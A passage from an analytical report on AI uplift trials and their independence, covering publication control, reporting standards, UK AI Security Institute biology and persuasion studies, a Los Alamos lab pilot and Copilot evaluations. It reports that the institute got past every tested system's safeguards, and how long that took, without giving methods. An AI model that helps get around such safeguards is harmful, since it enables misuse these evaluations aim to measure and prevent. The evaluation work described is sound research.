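| Trial with programmers | Not needed | None through access to the tools |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Yes | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report |
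| Review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes | Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| Frontier Risk Report | Yes | Companies could redact information or leave, but not veto the report |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its evaluations in a similar way. METR tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in early 2025 with no company involvement, while its tests of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 were partnerships. Readers can use this label to see where to look for restrictions, and anyone who publishes an uplift trial could include one.

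Independent trials have less access to models. A misuse trial usually needs a model with its safeguards turned off, and unless people can download the model, only its developer can supply that version. Developers therefore have the most control over publication in misuse trials, where the public most needs an outside check.

Paying evaluators does not solve this. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo, an AI evaluator, generally charges companies a market price, whereas METR accepts access and free tokens but no payment. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest. These rules reduce the temptation to please a client, though an evaluator may still want another contract. The contract also has to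 settle who can publish, because a client may refuse to release an honest evaluator's conclusions.

### When results are dangerous

Companies have a good reason to withhold some details of biology trials. A full report could show an attacker which steps most beginners fail, which mistakes ruin the work and which model helps most. Even a table of success rates for each step could help someone decide where to spend money or seek expert advice. This is why Active Site had a board review its laboratory trial before publication.

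Ho and Berg accept this argument but doubt that it explains everything companies leave out. Their example is elicitation, the step in which testers try to get the best answers from a model. Readers need to know whether testers tried hard enough, and a general description of their effort would not help an attacker. They also point out that the right amount of disclosure depends on the audience. A government deciding whether to restrict a model may need the full results, while the public may only need enough detail to judge whether the company's conclusion is reasonable.

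Apollo Research handles dangerous information by starting every project at its strictest level of secrecy and requiring staff to justify any wider release. This is safer than publishing first, but it would be a bad rule for a company's own misuse trials, because the people who judge whether a result is too dangerous to publish might also want to avoid embarrassment. A review board with no stake in the model could decide more credibly. It could release the hazardous details to a few vetted experts and the rest to everyone.

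Announcing that a particular public model greatly helps beginners could attract people who want to misuse it before the developer has improved its safeguards. A short delay would then be reasonable, as long as someone outside the company knows the result and the company must publish it by a set date.

### What companies can still publish

Most of the information readers need to assess a trial is harmless to publish. A company can disclose how many people it recruited and excluded, how it assigned them to groups, who graded the work and which version of the model participants used. It can publish the overall effect with its confidence interval while keeping the marking scheme secret. Active Site pre-registered its trial, so pre-registration is possible even for sensitive laboratory work.

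Several reporting standards ask for some of this information, but none fits misuse trials perfectly.

| Standard | Main purpose | Limitation for uplift trials |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT and CONSORT-AI | Reports of medical trials | Written for medicine |
| SPIRIT and SPIRIT-AI | Plans for medical trials | Written for medicine |
| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological tests of AI models | Excludes randomised trials with people |
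| AEF-1 | Independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations | Not specific to human trials |

Under CONSORT, researchers should report sample sizes, effect sizes with their uncertainty, and where to find the trial's registration and protocol. Under SPIRIT, they should state before the trial what authority funders and sponsors have over reporting, which is hard to determine for many AI trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains that CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the algorithm's version and how people interacted with it. These additions assume a fairly stable medical product, but a chatbot may change halfway through a trial.

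STREAM covers the reporting of automated ChemBio tests, so a company could follow it fully and still publish almost nothing about a trial with people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. METR, one of the main evaluators, says in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed to both STREAM and AEF-1, so it has helped write the rules for its own field.

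*Principles and Guidelines* is the closest fit. It proposes 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI, and names details that researchers often omit, including prompts, the exact model version, checks on whether controls used AI, and changes to the original plan. It also sets a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That would discourage exaggerated claims about coding tools, but in a misuse trial it could make it easier for a developer to dismiss a worrying result as not significant. The paper's emphasis on effect sizes and confidence intervals is more useful in misuse trials.

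A reporting checklist cannot reveal unreported trials, so the field needs a public registry where researchers list trials before they begin. Medicine made this change in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. Journals have less influence over AI companies, which can publish results in their own system cards. But governments, customers and outside evaluators could refuse to rely on unregistered trials.

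An entry would not have to reveal anything dangerous. It could state that a company had begun a biology trial with 100 novices per group, give the model's name and the reporting deadline, and describe the main outcome as the share of people who complete a confidential task. If the company stopped the trial early or withheld the result, the entry would remain, and readers would know that results were missing.

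## Trials that governments ran and studies they relied on

Several public bodies have paid for trials without money from AI companies or donors. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has studied novices in biology and tested whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has run a small laboratory trial. British departments have evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that is separate from GitHub Copilot, the programming tool. But governments also buy and promote AI and work with the companies that make it, so public funding does not remove every conflict of interest.

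### The UK institute's studies with novices

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Most of the tests involved only the models, but two findings concern people. In one study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, or recreating a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

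The size of the effect is much less clear, because the institute published an odds ratio without the underlying success rates. The table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean for different control groups.

| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The first row would be a small absolute change, while the third would mean AI had turned a task most novices fail into one most complete. The news site Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* that AI made novices "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, which is close to correct only if very few of the control group succeeded. The article also said the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory, when the institute had actually used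 the laboratory to check a selection of AI-written protocols and confirm that its scoring was realistic.

In its second finding, from laboratory work, the institute reported that novices can succeed at hard practical tasks when they have a language model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no sample size, success rate or control result, so the finding does not establish uplift.

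In Active Site's *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by contrast, people who used the models more did not perform better. Neither this pattern nor the earlier one shows much about whether heavier use affects performance, because people have more to ask both when they get further in an experiment and when they are stuck.

The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it avoids comparing individual models or developers. It also left out how many novices took part and whether it assigned them at random, which neither policy required. It said it aimed to publish more of its laboratory results later. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until that December, so officials and developers could act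 on evidence that nobody else could examine.

The institute also did not disclose whether its novices used models with safeguards. It has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. These methods work on a wide range of harmful requests, and they extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In principle, a government team could use them to run a misuse trial without asking a developer for a version with no safeguards. But safeguards are becoming harder to get around. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes for the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for those of another released six months later.

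### AI against champion debaters

The institute published far more about its work on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, which the institute funded and ran with the University of Oxford. Five of the eight authors worked at the institute, and two others were at Stanford and the London School of Economics.

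In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic. The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved opinions compared with that control group, and how much further AI moved them.

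| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

These experiments measured what a campaign might gain by replacing a person with AI. They were not uplift trials in the usual sense, because none of the human persuaders had AI to help them. A debater who could consult a model might do better than either a person or a model alone, or might do no better than the model alone.

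Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to help the human debaters. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the policies and spend about eight paid hours researching them. In the second experiment, debaters could also practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

But the chat rules favoured AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI models sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The models' advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information they can send. Real campaigns would have no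 reason to slow their AI down, but they would also let their staff paste in text.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Even if AI's effect was exactly 21.3 pence, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. The difference of 14.7 pence is much better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

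The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. Anyone who quotes the original figures as a measure of political danger should mention this decay, although campaigns could contact people more than once.

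These experiments are among the best documented in the field. The researchers pre-registered all four, though not the September follow-up, and they named the models and released their code and enough data to reproduce the results. They published only 24 example conversations, because the institute's policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties. The transcripts often contain personal details, and someone could use them with the opinion ratings to train a more persuasive model. The researchers did release measurements taken from the transcripts, and the institute could have done the same for its biology studies.

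The researchers declared no competing interests, and no AI company funded the work. The institute studies risks from advanced AI, so a striking result helps justify its budget. But that incentive gave it no obvious reason to slow the models down and publish the tie, or to report months later that most of the effect had disappeared.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot in which Los Alamos tested practical laboratory skill. Researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Each had to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

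| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The risk ratio in the first row is 3, but if o1 made no difference, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least three of the four successful people were in the o1 group. The gap shrinks to one person after the second attempt. The third row matters because the researchers had defined success as detecting the protein, and one person in each group finished the procedure without producing a detectable amount.

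The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where beginners struggle, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret because some successes depended on an expert. The researchers concluded that the control group found the task too easy for the trial to reveal much uplift, but warned that their own help might have made the task look easier than it was.

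The researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 with its "deep research" feature seemed to solve that problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. A trial that had started with the first version might have found that AI made people perform worse.

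Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research budget. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to both versions of ChatGPT, which they disclosed in their conflict-of-interest statement. They also thank two OpenAI employees for technical assistance and discussions. The published account does not describe any OpenAI role in the analysis or right to approve the paper. OpenAI's help may have made the trial more realistic, but it also means that a national laboratory relied on the developer for the product and for advice on using it.

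### Twenty-six minutes a day

The headline findings of two British government studies of Copilot seem to conflict. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported in June that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In August, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that time savings were improving productivity.

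The first study covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey on how much time Copilot saved them each day. The options ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

The survey had no control group, so it was not an uplift trial. People had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, and the programmers in METR's trial got that kind of estimate badly wrong. The survey also missed almost two thirds of the staff with licences. If those staff had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would have been about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but people who found Copilot useless may well have been less likely to fill in a survey about it. The Government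 Digital Service warned that the savings were self-reported and advised readers to consult other research on what such figures mean in practice.

The Department for Business and Trade studied part of the same trial. The department's 1,000 licences came from the cross-government experiment (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*), so the two evaluations are not independent tests of Copilot. They differ mainly in what they measured.

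About 70% of the department's Copilot licence holders had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. It asked licence holders to keep a diary of their tasks for a week, and 32% did. They estimated how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. The department then corrected these estimates by counting the time spent as a loss if someone did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available.

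This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Generating an image went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because people discarded many of the images or would never have made them otherwise. The saving on drafting a document fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. The 26-minute figure was not corrected this way, although some respondents may have allowed for wasted effort in their own estimates.

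The department also watched a few people work, in six sessions with Copilot and five without. It timed them and scored the quality of the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
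| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The department acknowledged that, with so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. The results still show why self-reports of time saved are incomplete. People with Copilot made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were worse. In the diaries, people had reported saving time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions the analysis took longer with Copilot and was of lower quality.

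The finding about productivity is weaker than it sounds. Productivity was one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions under it were mostly about time savings. The department explained in the body of the evaluation, but not in the summary, that it had collected little data on whether those savings led to more output. Some staff used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk, which may have been good for them without producing more work. Part of the evidence came from six colleagues without Copilot, who had not noticed any improvement in those who had it.

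A third evaluation had a better design because it included a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 colleagues who did not have it. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported a saving of 19 minutes a day. However, managers did not allocate licences at random, the outcomes were self-reported and nobody measured them before the trial, as Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* noted. A selection effect could therefore explain some of the difference between the groups.

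### Buyer, promoter and partner

A department deciding whether to buy thousands of licences should want an accurate answer, because a wrong one could leave it paying for a tool that does not work. But once ministers have announced that AI will transform public services, officials also have a reason to want favourable results. Both motives were present in the Copilot trial.

On the day the 26-minute figure came out, a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) called the trial a "landmark" that showed the government's "bold commitment" to technology. It also called the methodology robust, although the survey had no control group.

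Microsoft then used the result in its publicity. In an article about the government, it described itself as a "strategic technology partner" to the UK and presented the 26 minutes as time moved from administration to more important work. Microsoft was more careful in a newsletter, where it acknowledged that the results reflected what users had reported. The company and the Government Digital Service also hosted a webinar to present the findings, which was advertised in Microsoft's *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*. A customer's endorsement is more useful to a vendor than the vendor's own study, especially if readers assume that a government has no stake in the answer.

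None of this shows that Microsoft influenced the 26-minute estimate. The usage figures came from its dashboard, but the time savings came from a government survey. The Department for Business and Trade published a less favourable account two months after the ministerial statement, which suggests that officials could report inconvenient findings. However, its evaluators worked in the department's own digital, data and technology team, so they were not fully independent.

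The UK AI Security Institute has different conflicts of interest. It tests companies' safeguards in partnership with them and helps them fix the weaknesses it finds. When the UK government (2025) announced the institute's December report, it presented this work as a way to make AI safe enough to improve public services and support growth, and called AI central to its "mission of national renewal". The institute also forms partnerships on particular subjects, such as one on voice AI that it announced with ElevenLabs in February 2026.

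The institute needs companies' cooperation, so it may hesitate to embarrass them, as METR admitted it sometimes did. The institute did report that it had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, which reflects poorly on the developers. But it did not name the systems, so readers could not tie the result to any one company.

### Using a study is not the same as requiring one

Government reports have also cited trials that governments did not run, including RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 studies of bioweapon planning. Citing a study shows that officials found it useful for an argument, but they may not have trusted it or checked who paid for it. Ministers more clearly trusted the Copilot figure, because they vouched for the method as well as repeating the number.

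Rules could give officials better evidence to cite. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks. The code lists human uplift studies among the possible methods, along with automated tests and red-teaming. It also asks companies to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for an evaluator and cannot find one.

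The code does not require an independent uplift trial. A company could run its own trial with human participants and hire outsiders to test only the model, or skip human trials and rely on other methods.

Requiring a new trial for every model would be impractical, as Active Site's experience showed. The Los Alamos researchers suggested that a consortium could instead run one or more large trials, identify exactly where AI helped people, and base automated tests for later models on those findings. Regulators could require developers to contribute money and model access to the consortium while leaving the design, analysis and publication to others.
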